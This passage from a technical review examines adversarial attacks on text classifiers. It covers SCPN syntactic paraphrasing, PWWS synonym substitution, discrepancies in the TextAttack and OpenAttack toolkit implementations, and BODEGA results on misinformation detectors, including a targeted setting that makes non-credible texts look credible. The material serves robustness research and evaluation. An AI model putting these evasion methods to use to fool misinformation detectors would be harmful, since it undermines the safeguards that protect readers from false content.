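An attacker rewriting a new sentence has no target parse to give the network, and writing one by hand would mean planning the position of every noun and verb. A template is much easier to supply, but SCPN did badly in preliminary tests with templates alone. It often lost the meaning of the original sentence and produced short, formulaic ones. It seems to rely on the full parse to determine the length of the output and the order of its clauses.

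Iyyer and colleagues use a second network, the parse generator, to expand a template into a full parse. It has the same architecture as SCPN, but its inputs are the target template and the parse of the original sentence, without the words. The original parse indicates roughly how much material the new sentence has to hold. The two networks are trained separately and run one after the other.

Iyyer and colleagues used the twenty most frequent templates in ParaNMT-50M. They acknowledge that this is a simple choice and that some templates will not suit some sentences, so they filter the results. A paraphrase must have an n-gram overlap (the share of short word sequences in common) of at least 0.5 with the original. Its similarity in meaning to the original, as measured by an embedding model by Wieting and Gimpel, must be at least 0.7.

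That embedding model represents a sentence by averaging embeddings of its words and of three-character sequences within it. The average takes almost no account of word order, so a good paraphrase with its clauses rearranged will still score highly, which suits SCPN. But the filter is also poor at catching rewrites that keep the words and change who did what, because "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would score as nearly identical.

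### One sentence through the pipeline

The following example shows the attack on "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer", a sentence from a film review in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST).

1. A parser analyses the sentence. At the top level it has a subject, "there", and a verb phrase that contains everything else.
2. The attacker picks the template `(S(PP)(,)(NP)(VP))`, which stands for a prepositional phrase, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase.
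3. The parse generator fills in the lower levels. It has to make the opening phrase large enough for a verb and its object, and leave a short subject and verb phrase for the end.
4. SCPN reads the sentence and the new parse, and writes "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure."
5. The filters compare the two versions. Leaving out punctuation, they share eight of their nine words and five of their eight two-word sequences, so the paraphrase passes an overlap threshold of 0.5 on either count.
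6. The victim model classifies the paraphrase and gets it wrong.

Apart from "a" becoming "the", only the word order has changed. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 6 with other templates. In the code that Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues released, the two networks are separate files, and users must parse their sentences with the Stanford parser before running either one.

### When the template does not suit the sentence

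The results are worse when the sentence has nothing to put in the slots of the template. Iyyer and colleagues show several rewrites of "you seem to be an excellent burglar when the time comes":

| SCPN's output | Template | Template in words |
|---|---|---|
| "when the time comes, you'll be a great thief" | `(S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP))` | Subordinate clause, comma, subject, verb phrase |
| "can i get a good burglar when the time comes?" | `(SQ(MD)(SBARQ))` | Question that opens with a modal verb, such as "can" |
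| "look at the time the thief comes" | `(S(NP)(IN)(NP)(NP)(VP))` | Noun phrase, preposition, two more noun phrases, verb phrase |

The first template fits because the original has a subordinate clause that can move to the front. Iyyer and colleagues mark only the last output as a failure, but the second is hardly a paraphrase either, because the original compliments a burglar and the output asks for a burglar. The last output shares three of its seven words with the original, so the overlap filter would probably remove it, but the second shares five of its ten and could pass.

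Some paraphrases that lose part of the original meaning are still counted as adversarial examples. One positive review in SST calls a film "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style". With a template that starts with an adverb, SCPN's paraphrase begins "so he's filmed in a natural, unforced style" and omits "moody, heartbreaking", which was some of the evidence for the positive label. The victim model misclassified the paraphrase, and Iyyer and colleagues list it among their adversarial examples.

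Parser errors can also lead to incorrect paraphrases. In one test sentence, Grishanov is aware of the irony of the situation and thinks that Zacharias did not deserve to die. The parser analyzed the structure of the reference paraphrase incorrectly, so the template was wrong. SCPN's output left out Grishanov and made Zacharias the one aware of the irony.

### How often the output has the requested form

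Iyyer and colleagues tested how well SCPN controls grammar, using sentence pairs from ParaNMT-50M that they had kept out of training. They gave SCPN the first sentence of each pair and the grammatical form of the second, then checked whether the output had the same template as the second sentence. The templates matched 64.5% of the time when SCPN received the second sentence's full parse, and 51.6% of the time when it received a parse that the parse generator had made from the template. Plain back-translation, which has no target form, matched by chance 11.1% of the time.

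The mismatches with the template arise when SCPN turns the parse into words, since 99.9% of the generated parses matched it. These parses can still differ from true ones at the lower levels, for example by having no slot for one of the clauses, and Iyyer and colleagues suspect that this causes the decoder's mistakes. They also point out that an exact match is a strict test, since many of the outputs that failed it differed by only one phrase.

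Later researchers tested the same trained network and got higher figures. Huang and Chang (2021), in *Generating Syntactically Controlled Paraphrases without Using Annotated Parallel Pairs*, found that its output matched the target template 83.9% of the time with full parses. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Syntactically-Informed Unsupervised Paraphrasing with Non-Parallel Data*, measured 97.0% with full parses and 71.6% with templates. All three tests used pairs from ParaNMT-50M, but the later ones were probably easier. In Huang and Chang's test, back-translation matched the target template 29.0% of the time even though it doesn't use the template, compared with 11.1% in the original test. Wherever researchers tried both full parses and templates, full parses gave better control.

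The published attack uses only templates, so a large share of its paraphrases, perhaps close to half, do not have the form the attacker asked for. A paraphrase in the wrong form may fool a classifier equally well, but a tester who wants to know which constructions a model handles badly needs to parse the outputs and sort them by their actual form.

### How many examples the attack breaks

Iyyer and colleagues attacked bidirectional LSTMs on two datasets, SST and SICK. SST contains long, varied sentences from film reviews, which the model labels as positive or negative. SICK contains pairs of short, simple sentences, and the model predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. On SICK, the attack rewrites only the first sentence.

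The SCPN experiments generated ten paraphrases of each input, one for each of ten templates drawn at random from the twenty. A correctly classified input counted as broken if the model misclassified at least one of its paraphrases. The baseline also had ten attempts per input, which were its ten most probable back-translations.

| Dataset | Victim's test accuracy | Broken by SCPN | Broken by back-translation |
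|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 83.1% | 41.8% | 20.2% |
| SICK | 82.1% | 33.8% | 20.4% |

These are shares of all the held-out examples, so they are lower than the attack success rates. If the victim models were about as accurate on these examples as on the test sets, SCPN's success rate was around 50% on SST and 41% on SICK.

SCPN broke about twice as many examples as back-translation on SST and about two thirds more on SICK, probably because its ten attempts differ more from the original and from each other. Back-translation mostly swaps words, as when it changed an actor's "frailty" to "weakness". Iyyer and colleagues tried to make the back-translations more varied with a different search procedure, but crowd workers then judged 49% of them not to be paraphrases. Crowd workers gave about 77% of SCPN's adversarial examples their original label on both datasets, which suggests that most of these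 paraphrases hadn't changed the correct answer.

Some of the successful changes were small. On SICK, moving "at the base of the waterfall" to just after "the man" changed a prediction from "implies" to "neither". On SST, the victim correctly classified "I'd have to say the star and director are the big problems here" as negative. SCPN's version was "By the way, you know, the star and director are the big problems", whose chatty opening shows the influence of film subtitles. The victim classified this version as positive.

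SCPN writes all ten paraphrases before the victim classifies any of them, so the victim's output doesn't influence how they are written. The attacker then keeps the ones the victim misclassifies. If a paraphrase lowers the probability of the correct class without changing the prediction, SCPN cannot build on it as PWWS would. Iyyer and colleagues suggest that feedback from the victim could guide the choice of templates, but they left this for future work.

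The share of examples that SCPN breaks also depends on how the attack is set up. Yang and colleagues repeated the attack on SST with a similar LSTM and ten templates per sentence, and it broke far fewer examples than in the original study. Huang and Chang ran it on SST-2, a version of the same data, with five paraphrases per sentence, and it succeeded more often than in the original study.

| Study | Victim's accuracy | Paraphrases per sentence | Broken |
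|---|---|---|---|
| Iyyer and colleagues | 83.1% | 10 | 41.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | 84.6% | 10 | 29.2% |
| Huang and Chang | 91.9% | 5 | 46.7% |

The attack succeeded most often against the most accurate victim, with half as many attempts, so differences between the victims are unlikely to explain the differences in results. The templates and filters are more plausible causes. Yang and colleagues used the ten most frequent templates instead of a random ten out of twenty, and filtered with a different measure of overlap. Huang and Chang required an overlap of only 0.3 for paraphrases from their own system. If they used the same threshold for SCPN's paraphrases, more distorted sentences would have reached the victim. A result for SCPN is hard to interpret without knowing which templates and filters were used.

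### Later syntax-controlled paraphrasers

Several later systems try to preserve more of the meaning when the target form is awkward. *Controllable Paraphrase Generation with a Syntactic Exemplar* (2019) replaced the target parse with an example sentence whose structure the output should imitate. Kumar, Ahuja and colleagues (2020), in *Syntax-guided Controlled Generation of Paraphrases*, used parses again, but their network, SGCP, processes each one as a tree because, they argue, writing it as a string loses information about how the parts of the sentence relate. SGCP also generates the paraphrase in one stage, without a parse generator.

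SGCP lets the user choose how many levels of the parse tree to follow. In one example, it rewrote "what are pure substances? what are some examples?" using the parse of another question. With four levels of that parse, it produced "what are pure substances?", which drops the request for examples. With six, it produced "what are some examples of pure substances?" With all seven, it followed the other question too closely and ended with "a pure substance". The best number of levels for a given sentence may therefore lie between the two used in an SCPN template and the full parse.

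Human judges rated how well each system preserved the meaning of questions from the website Quora, on a scale from 1 to 4. SGCP averaged 2.70 with full parses and SCPN averaged 1.63. But Kumar and colleagues had retrained SCPN for this comparison on about 140,000 pairs, compared with over 50 million for the original. The result suggests that SCPN's design needs a lot of data, but it is weak evidence of how well the published network preserves meaning.

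Another approach is to choose better templates. Sun, Ma and Peng (2021), in *AESOP*, look for sentences in the training data with a similar parse to the source, and sample from the forms that their paraphrases took. AESOP's network starts from BART, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. Human judges checked ten outputs per sentence from each system:

| Accepted as paraphrases | Quora questions | ParaNMT sentences |
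|---|---|---|
| SCPN | 33.0% | 17.4% |
| AESOP with SCPN's ten templates | 58.0% | 49.0% |
| AESOP with its own templates | 65.0% | 70.6% |

Most of the improvement came from the stronger network, since AESOP did much better than SCPN even with the same templates. Choosing templates to suit the sentence added 7 points on the Quora questions and about 22 on the ParaNMT sentences. The judges saw all ten of SCPN's outputs, including any that its filters would have removed, so these figures probably understate the quality of the paraphrases that the published attack sends to a victim model.

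SCPN also needs millions of paraphrase pairs, which do not exist for most languages. Huang and Chang's system, SynPG, learns from single sentences. It receives a sentence's parse and its words without their order, and learns to reconstruct the sentence. The network has to get the word order from the parse, so a user can later supply a different parse to obtain a paraphrase. SynPG matched the requested template less often than SCPN on ParaNMT (71.0% against 83.9%). Yang and colleagues also trained a system without pairs, and it broke 28.0% of SST examples, almost as many as SCPN did in the same test. An attacker working in English therefore has little reason to replace SCPN with either system, but both could be useful in other languages.

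*ParaAMR* (2023) improved the training data instead. It is a dataset of paraphrases made by turning sentences into graphs of their meaning and back into text, which produces several different structures for each source sentence. A syntax-controlled paraphraser based on BART performed better when trained on this dataset than on earlier ones.

Sun, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks*, found that the ChatGPT of that year, given five worked examples, was worse at rewriting sentences into a given grammatical form than AESOP, which has only 140 million parameters. ChatGPT was better at imitating the structure of an example sentence than at following a parse. Xefteri, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference*, saw similar problems with GPT-4. In one case the target parse had only "a"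 and a noun, but GPT-4 added an adjective and wrote "a big problem". Both studies used models that are now well out of date, so they do not show how well current ones would do.

Xefteri and colleagues got much better control by guiding the model as it generates text. Their method extends many partial sentences in parallel, scores how well each fits the target parse so far, and replaces the poor ones with copies of the good ones. With Llama3-8B, a small open model, this raised a score for agreement with the target parse from 35 to about 93 out of 100. The method generates new sentences to fit a parse rather than paraphrasing existing ones, so an attacker would still need a way to keep the original meaning.

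## Do the standard toolkits run the attacks as they were published?

The standard toolkits' versions of PWWS and SCPN differ from the published attacks, and some of the differences are large enough to affect results. Many researchers who use either attack as a baseline run it through one of two Python toolkits, TextAttack from the University of Virginia or OpenAttack from Tsinghua University, so that they don't have to re-implement it. Morris and colleagues write that re-implementing an attack is often slow and error-prone because the original source code is missing, and that papers leave out small details, which makes it hard to replicate results precisely.

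### TextAttack's PWWS

TextAttack's PWWS recipe (its term for a ready-made attack) takes synonyms from WordNet, as the paper does, but has a smaller search space because it leaves out the named-entity swap. According to a comment in TextAttack's code, the swap is omitted because it needs the full dataset and its labels in advance. In the film review with the "1/10" rating, the published attack flipped the label just by changing the rating to "7". TextAttack's version would have to change other words.

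The recipe also never replaces stopwords, common words such as "the" and "in". This probably improves the altered texts. For example, WordNet lists "In", the chemical symbol, as a synonym of "indium", so an attack without this rule could in principle replace "in" with "indium". Both restrictions leave TextAttack with fewer altered texts to try, so its PWWS should succeed somewhat less often than the published attack and make victim models look a little more robust.

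Another difference helps the attack. The published algorithm fixes each word's substitute at the start, but TextAttack picks the best substitute again when it reaches the word, as the pseudocode in Yoo and colleagues shows. This takes more queries. For three words with four candidates each, the published algorithm needs at most 19, and TextAttack needs up to 1 + 3 + 12 + 12 = 28. Four of the 28 are repeats, because the rest of the text is still unchanged when TextAttack replaces the first word.

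### A different order of replacement

TextAttack also ranks the words differently, at least in versions before 0.3.11 (August 2026). The published score for a word is its softmax weight times ΔP*, the largest drop in the true class's probability that a synonym can cause. TextAttack multiplies the same weight by the highest value of 1 − P(true class) from any synonym. A comment in the code describes this value as the "largest change in score", but the code never subtracts the original text's score.

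Write c for 1 − P(y | x), the probability that the victim gives to the wrong classes before the attack starts. Then

1 − P(y | x*ᵢ) = ΔP*ᵢ + c

and TextAttack's score for the i-th word is softmax(S)ᵢ × (ΔP*ᵢ + c).

TextAttack also leaves out the subtraction when it computes saliency, so the softmax input is Sᵢ + c instead of Sᵢ. This doesn't change the weights, because adding the same number to every input of a softmax leaves its output unchanged. But adding c to every ΔP* shifts the scores by different amounts, because each sum is then multiplied by a different weight.

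The three-word review from the earlier explanation of PWWS shows the effect. The victim model gives the true class a probability of 0.90, so c is 0.10. The best synonym for "film" now lowers the true class's probability by 0.35.

| Word | Softmax weight | ΔP* | Published score | ΔP* + c | TextAttack's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.433 | 0.20 | 0.087 | 0.30 | 0.130 |
| film | 0.276 | 0.35 | 0.097 | 0.45 | 0.124 |
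| really | 0.290 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.15 | 0.044 |

The published formula ranks "film" first, whereas TextAttack ranks "great" first. Here both attacks replace both words, because neither replacement alone brings the probability below 0.5. If the victim model had started at 0.80, with the same saliencies and the same drops in probability, replacing "film" would have lowered the probability to 0.45 and flipped the label. TextAttack would have replaced "great" first, reached 0.60, and needed a second replacement.

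Adding c gives saliency more influence over the order in which words are replaced. Under the published formula, a word whose best synonym has no effect scores zero, but in TextAttack it can outrank a word whose best synonym does have an effect. For example, if c is 0.10, a word with a saliency of 0.50 and a ΔP* of zero comes before a word with a saliency of zero and a ΔP* of 0.05.

The two orders should usually be similar when the victim model is very confident, because c is then close to zero. In the three-word example, they agree once the starting probability is above about 0.94. The difference is likely to matter more for less confident models and for tasks with many classes, where a model can classify a text correctly while giving the right class a fairly low probability.

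Nobody seems to have measured how much this changes PWWS's results overall. Yoo and colleagues used TextAttack for all the attacks in their comparison of search methods, so their figures for PWWS probably come from TextAttack's order, not the published one. Their paper describes a third formula, which multiplies the two changes in score directly and doesn't mention the softmax. Rebuilding PWWS from this description would produce another version of the attack, in which saliency has far more influence.

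### OpenAttack's PWWS

According to OpenAttack's *Attackers API* documentation, the toolkit's PWWS needs the victim's probabilities, like the original. It has no setting for labelled texts from the task, so it presumably leaves out the named-entity swap as well. Users can supply their own source of synonyms and a list of words that the attack must not change, so "OpenAttack's PWWS" may have searched different sets of texts in different papers.

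The toolkits also blank out words differently. By default, OpenAttack writes the unknown token in angle brackets, while TextAttack writes it in square brackets, which is the version in BERT's vocabulary. Unless the user changes the setting, a BERT victim attacked through OpenAttack will probably process the placeholder as a few stray characters, which could change the saliencies.

### OpenAttack's SCPN

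OpenAttack loads a trained SCPN and a trained parse generator, so it paraphrases much as Iyyer and colleagues described. It differs from the published attack mostly in what it feeds the networks and what it does with their output.

By default, OpenAttack's version of SCPN uses the same ten templates for every text, whereas the original experiments drew ten at random from a list of twenty. Five of OpenAttack's templates describe a command, a standalone noun phrase, a standalone subordinate clause, a list item, and a question that opens with a word such as "why" or "how", rather than a complete statement. Few film reviews or news items can take these forms without losing or changing some of their meaning.

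The published SCPN attack removed bad paraphrases with two filters, one for overlap in wording and one for similarity in meaning. OpenAttack has neither filter, so it would submit even "look at the time the thief comes", SCPN's failed paraphrase of the sentence about an excellent burglar, and count a changed prediction as a success. Its success rates should therefore be higher than they would be with the filters, and more of the successes will be invalid.

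Long texts are a bigger problem. OpenAttack gives SCPN the whole text as if it were one sentence, and the network outputs at most 40 words or word fragments. That is enough for most single sentences, which are what Iyyer and colleagues attacked. The IMDB reviews in the experiments by Maheshwary and colleagues averaged 215 words, so a paraphrase of a typical one could be less than a fifth as long as the original. If the label flips, the victim may be reacting to the missing text, so results for OpenAttack's SCPN on long documents are weak evidence of how changes in grammar affect the victim.

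Several smaller details also affect the output:

- The code converts the text to lower case, which is an extra change for any victim that distinguishes capitals.
- It drops word fragments that are not in SCPN's vocabulary before the network reads the text. SCPN's copy mechanism, which is meant to carry over rare names, can't copy something that the network never received.
- When writing a paraphrase, the network keeps only the three most promising partial sentences at each step (a beam of 3).
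- If the parser produces a label that the network doesn't know, the attack gives up on that text without querying the victim, and the text counts as a failure.

The victim classifies all ten paraphrases, and OpenAttack returns the first one in template order that changes the prediction. This affects any measure of fluency or similarity, because a later paraphrase might also have fooled the victim while staying closer to the original. The success rate stays the same, since one success is enough.

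SCPN is not among the 21 attack recipes that Morris and colleagues list for TextAttack 0.3.11. The closest thing in the toolkit is a function that creates extra training data by back-translation, the method that SCPN was originally compared with. Anyone who runs PWWS in TextAttack therefore has to get SCPN from elsewhere, and differences between the two results may then come from the filters and the way queries are counted, as well as from the attacks.

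### Do the toolkits reproduce published results?

Morris and colleagues compared the success rates reported in five attack papers with those of TextAttack's own versions. PWWS was not one of the five, so there is no direct check of its recipe. The table shows the largest gap in success rate for each of the five attacks, which gives some idea of how far a re-implementation can be from the original.

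| Attack | Victim and data | Published | TextAttack | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm (synonyms) | LSTM, IMDB | 97.0% | 73.0% | Stricter filters |
| BAE (words suggested by BERT) | LSTM, IMDB | 73.2% | 88.8% | Victim trained with different word embeddings |
| DeepWordBug (misspellings) | LSTM, AG's News | 72.5% | 83.4% | None |
| Particle swarm optimization (synonyms) | BERT, SNLI (sentence pairs) | 78.9% | 91.8% | More synonyms to choose from |
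| TextFooler (synonyms) | BERT, IMDB | 85.0% | 100.0% | None |

Most of the results were closer than this. TextAttack's results were within 5 percentage points of the published figure in 10 of 18 cases, but more than 10 points away in 6. Where Morris and colleagues explain a gap, they attribute it to a different search space or victim model, not a programming error. TextAttack's PWWS also has a different search space from the original, so a gap of similar size would not be surprising.

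The later experiments by Yoo and colleagues can't provide the missing comparison, because they used different datasets than Ren and colleagues did and added filters that the published PWWS doesn't have.

### How up to date the toolkits are

In 2026, TextAttack added recipes for Bad Characters, which inserts invisible or look-alike characters, and LEAP. Both are in version 0.3.11, which Morris and colleagues released that August. Neither was in a June 2025 list of TextAttack's files, and LEAP was still missing from the documentation in July 2026. The attacks come from papers published in 2021 and 2023.

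LEAP is more relevant to PWWS because it also replaces words with WordNet synonyms. It searches with a variant of particle swarm optimization, so it can return to words it has already considered, which PWWS does not do. However, LEAP limits the percentage of words it may change and PWWS does not, so running the two recipes as supplied would not be a fair test of their search methods.

OpenAttack seems to have stopped growing. Zeng and colleagues counted 15 attacks in it in August 2021, and *OpenAttack by thunlp*, an entry on the open-source project tracker SourcePulse, gave the same number in September 2025. The entry rated the project inactive, with the last change to the code two years earlier, so recent results for OpenAttack's SCPN probably all come from the same code.

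### What a paper needs to report

A paper's results can be compared with other papers' only if it states the toolkit and version, the constraints, the query limit, the sample of texts, and, for SCPN, the templates.

The version matters because the developers have changed attacks without changing their names. According to TextAttack's *Releases*, version 0.2.15 fixed a bug that made the reported number of queries too low. It also fixed the component that BAE and BERT-Attack use to suggest words, which had been trying the least likely words first. While that fault was present, PWWS would have looked better than it should in a comparison with either attack. Version 0.3.7, from 2022, reduced the number of queries that word-ranking attacks need when they can't change some words, as PWWS can't change stopwords. BERT-Attack has since changed again, and now tries 8 candidates per word by default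 instead of the original paper's 48, to save time.

Constraints can affect the results more than anything else on the list. Yoo and colleagues attacked the same BERT model on the same Yelp reviews, replacing words in PWWS's order but with three sources of synonyms, each with its own filters. The success rate was 35.3% with neighbours in an embedding space, 58.2% with WordNet and 95.1% with HowNet. For this reason, Morris and colleagues advise against comparing TextAttack's recipes as supplied. For SCPN, a paper should report the templates, filter thresholds and maximum output length, and whether the attack rewrote whole documents or single sentences.

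A query limit can change which attack looks best. On Yelp and MR, Yoo and colleagues found that attacks which rank the words first did well with few queries, but full greedy search and beam search, which develops several altered texts at once, overtook them when more queries were allowed. A low limit can stop PWWS early because it makes so many queries before it replaces anything. TextAttack (2022) fixed its PWWS code for cases in which the attack reached the limit while it was still blanking out words. The code now gives the untested words a score of zero and ends the search. With a low enough limit, a long text can therefore count as robust because PWWS ran out of queries before changing it.

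Papers should also explain how they count queries. TextAttack stores the victim's outputs to avoid running it twice on the same text. In a test by Morris and colleagues, the genetic algorithm made an average of 1,029 queries per text, but 736 of them were repeats covered by the stored outputs. The victim ran only about 293 times per text, which is the number that would matter to an attacker who pays for each query. Yoo and colleagues averaged only over the texts on which the attack succeeded, so their figures leave out the queries made in failed attacks.

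Small samples make success rates imprecise. Morris and colleagues used 1,000 texts from most datasets but only 100 from IMDB, because some attacks would have taken more than four days to run on 1,000 reviews. If an attack's true success rate is 85%, a random sample of 100 texts will usually give a figure within about 7 percentage points of that, and a sample of 1,000 within about 2.

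## Which attack fools classifiers more often, and how many queries does it need?

PWWS changes the classifier's prediction more often than SCPN in most studies that ran both attacks, but it uses at least ten times as many queries. When any change of label counts as a success, the two attacks often have similar success rates. PWWS does far better when the altered text must also resemble the original.

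### The BODEGA benchmark

The most detailed comparison comes from Przybyła and colleagues, who built BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on classifiers that detect misinformation. In each of its four tasks, the classifier labels a text as credible or non-credible.

| Task | What counts as non-credible | Texts attacked | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | A sentence that uses a propaganda technique | 416 | 24 words |
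| Fact checking | A claim that the accompanying evidence refutes | 405 | 41 words |
| Rumours | A Twitter thread that starts with a rumour | 415 | 320 words |
| News bias | An article from a hyperpartisan source | 400 | 709 words |

The average lengths come from a later study on the same tasks, *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024).

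Przybyła and colleagues tested four classifiers, all now well out of date: a bidirectional LSTM, BERT, and the 2-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Gemma, an open language model that Google released in 2024. They trained each classifier on each task, then attacked it with eight methods from OpenAttack, with no limit on queries. The SCPN results therefore apply to OpenAttack's version, which has no filters and writes at most 40 words or word fragments.

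### How BODEGA scores an attack

BODEGA gives each attacked text a score that is the product of three numbers:

score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

- Confusion is 1 if the victim's label changes and 0 if it doesn't.
- Semantic similarity comes from BLEURT, a neural network that rates how closely one sentence matches another in meaning, from 0 to 1. For longer texts, BODEGA pairs up the most similar sentences and averages their ratings.
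- Character similarity is 1 − d/L. Here d is the edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other, and L is the length of the longer text.

Changing "playful" to "naughty" in the one-line review "I watch a smart, sweet and playful romantic comedy." takes 7 edits in a text of 51 characters, so character similarity is 1 − 7/51 = 0.86. If the label changes and BLEURT gives 0.80, the score is 1 × 0.80 × 0.86 = 0.69. An attack's overall score is its average over all texts, with failures counted as zero. An attack that scored 0.69 on six texts out of ten and failed on the rest would get 0.41.

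Average confusion differs from attack success rate because it covers all the texts, including those the victim misclassified before the attack. Changing a wrong answer to the right one therefore also counts. This matters most for propaganda, where the victims were least accurate.

### The results

The first table averages results over the four victims and compares PWWS and SCPN with the highest-scoring attack on each task. That attack was either BERT-Attack, which replaces words with ones BERT suggests for the context, or a genetic algorithm, which recombines the most promising altered texts.

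| Task | Attack | Labels changed | Semantic similarity | Character similarity | Score | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | PWWS | 74% | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.46 | 132 |
| | SCPN | 54% | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 12 |
| | Genetic algorithm | 84% | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 887 |
| Fact checking | PWWS | 69% | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 226 |
| | SCPN | 66% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.07 | 12 |
| | BERT-Attack | 83% | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.57 | 153 |
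| Rumours | PWWS | 46% | 0.46 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 1,107 |
| | SCPN | 41% | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 11 |
| | BERT-Attack | 62% | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.25 | 860 |
| News bias | PWWS | 79% | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 2,052 |
| | SCPN | 82% | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 12 |
| | BERT-Attack | 90% | 0.63 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 910 |

PWWS changed more labels than SCPN on three tasks and slightly fewer on news articles. Its score was at least four times as high as SCPN's on every task.

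The next table gives the share of labels changed for each victim, with the score in brackets. It omits semantic and character similarity because, for a given attack and task, neither varied by more than 0.05 between victims. The last column gives the best attack and its average number of queries.

| Task | Victim | PWWS | SCPN | Best attack | Which attack (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | LSTM | 84% (0.53) | 55% (0.12) | 88% (0.54) | Genetic (782) |
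| | BERT | 75% (0.47) | 47% (0.09) | 84% (0.50) | Genetic (962) |
| | Gemma 2B | 74% (0.45) | 62% (0.14) | 84% (0.50) | Genetic (876) |
| | Gemma 7B | 64% (0.38) | 51% (0.10) | 78% (0.44) | Genetic (926) |
| Fact checking | LSTM | 82% (0.57) | 75% (0.08) | 90% (0.61) | Genetic (841) |
| | BERT | 69% (0.48) | 90% (0.09) | 77% (0.53) | BERT-Attack (147) |
| | Gemma 2B | 63% (0.43) | 51% (0.06) | 83% (0.57) | BERT-Attack (192) |
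| | Gemma 7B | 62% (0.42) | 50% (0.06) | 85% (0.58) | BERT-Attack (142) |
| Rumours | LSTM | 64% (0.29) | 55% (0.01) | 71% (0.32) | Genetic (3,150) |
| | BERT | 38% (0.16) | 38% (0.01) | 46% (0.20) | Genetic (4,425) |
| | Gemma 2B | 46% (0.21) | 38% (0.01) | 73% (0.30) | BERT-Attack (703) |
| | Gemma 7B | 37% (0.17) | 34% (0.01) | 52% (0.21) | BERT-Attack (977) |
| News bias | LSTM | 93% (0.44) | 94% (0.00) | 98% (0.64) | BERT-Attack (488) |
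| | BERT | 82% (0.38) | 92% (0.00) | 96% (0.60) | BERT-Attack (648) |
| | Gemma 2B | 82% (0.38) | 69% (0.00) | 91% (0.55) | BERT-Attack (943) |
| | Gemma 7B | 60% (0.28) | 73% (0.00) | 75% (0.45) | BERT-Attack (1,561) |

PWWS changed more labels than SCPN in 11 of the 16 cases, SCPN changed more in 4, and they tied in one. PWWS was never the best attack, but against the LSTM on propaganda it came within 0.01 of the genetic algorithm with a sixth of the queries.

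On the propaganda task, most of the gap in scores between PWWS and SCPN comes from how much of the text each attack alters. PWWS changed about 1.4 times as many labels as SCPN, but its semantic similarity score was 1.8 times as high and its character similarity score 1.9 times as high. Przybyła and colleagues think that attacks which make local changes do better than SCPN because they can try more candidates, but this is only part of the explanation.

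The difference in similarity comes from how the attacks work. PWWS can use the victim's probabilities to combine several small changes that would each fail alone, whereas SCPN succeeds only if one of its ten rewrites changes the label by itself. Ten attempts are often enough because each rewrite changes so much of the text. If the attempts were independent, each would need a 7.5% chance of success to produce SCPN's 54% success rate on propaganda.

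### When only one direction counts

BODEGA also has a targeted version, which is closer to what someone spreading misinformation would want. It includes only non-credible texts that the victim has correctly identified, and the attack has to get them labelled credible. SCPN changed more labels than PWWS in 15 of the 16 targeted cases:

| Labels changed, PWWS / SCPN | LSTM | BERT | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B |
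|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 92% / 98% | 72% / 79% | 73% / 74% | 71% / 86% |
| Fact checking | 73% / 100% | 47% / 97% | 33% / 100% | 37% / 100% |
| Rumours | 95% / 84% | 75% / 90% | 89% / 95% | 88% / 98% |
| News bias | 89% / 95% | 64% / 95% | 97% / 99% | 40% / 65% |

The fact-checking results suggest why. Against both Gemma models, SCPN succeeded on 100% of the refuted claims but on only about half of all the texts. Refuted claims make up about half of the texts, so nearly all of SCPN's successes must have changed the label from "refuted" to "supported". The Gemma models apparently classify almost anything SCPN writes as supported. If so, the 100% success rate reflects how these models label garbled input, and is poor evidence of how they handle unfamiliar grammar.

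PWWS had the opposite pattern. It changed the label on 37% of the refuted claims that Gemma 7B had correctly labeled, and the same arithmetic implies over 80% for the supported ones. Some of these successes are probably invalid, because changing one word can make a supported claim false. For example, BERT-Attack changed the year in a claim that *Hannah and Her Sisters* is a 1986 film to 1987. The evidence gave 1986, so "refuted" became the correct label.

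SCPN's scores stayed low in the targeted version too. The highest was 0.20, against the LSTM on propaganda, where PWWS scored 0.63.

### How the number of queries grows

SCPN needs almost the same number of queries for every text. Its averages fit a rule of eleven queries per text plus one more for each success. It averaged 11.50 queries when it changed 50% of the labels and 12.00 when it changed all of them.

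The number of queries PWWS needs depends mainly on the length of the text. PWWS averaged about 5.5 queries per word on the two tasks with short texts and about 3 on the two with long ones. The classifier under attack made little difference. On news articles, PWWS needed between 2,022 and 2,071 queries whether it changed 93% of the labels or 60%, because it makes nearly all its queries before it replaces any words. BERT-Attack can stop sooner when the classifier is easy to fool, and its average on the same articles ranged from 488 to 1,561 queries.

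An attacker limited to a dozen queries per text could run SCPN on any text, but PWWS could not finish scoring the words in an average propaganda sentence, because it blanks out each of the 24 words in turn and uses one query for each.

### Why SCPN's scores are so low on long texts

SCPN changed 82% of the labels on news articles, but its score rounds to zero against every victim. The limit on its output length is enough to explain this, because even a perfect copy of each article's first 40 words would have scored close to zero. Shortening a text takes at least as many deletions as the difference in length, so character similarity can't exceed the shorter text's length divided by the longer one's. If SCPN replaces a 709-word article with 40 words, the maximum similarity is about 0.06. For a 320-word thread, it is about 0.13. The measured averages were 0.02 and 0.11.

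The limit explains much less on the short texts. An average propaganda sentence has 24 words and fits easily, yet SCPN's semantic similarity was only 0.38 there, compared with 0.67 for PWWS. A more likely cause is that SCPN was trained on short sentences, many of them film subtitles. Fact-checking texts are even less like those sentences, because each contains evidence followed by a claim, and SCPN treats the whole text as one sentence. Its semantic similarity fell to 0.30 on this task, which is consistent with that explanation.

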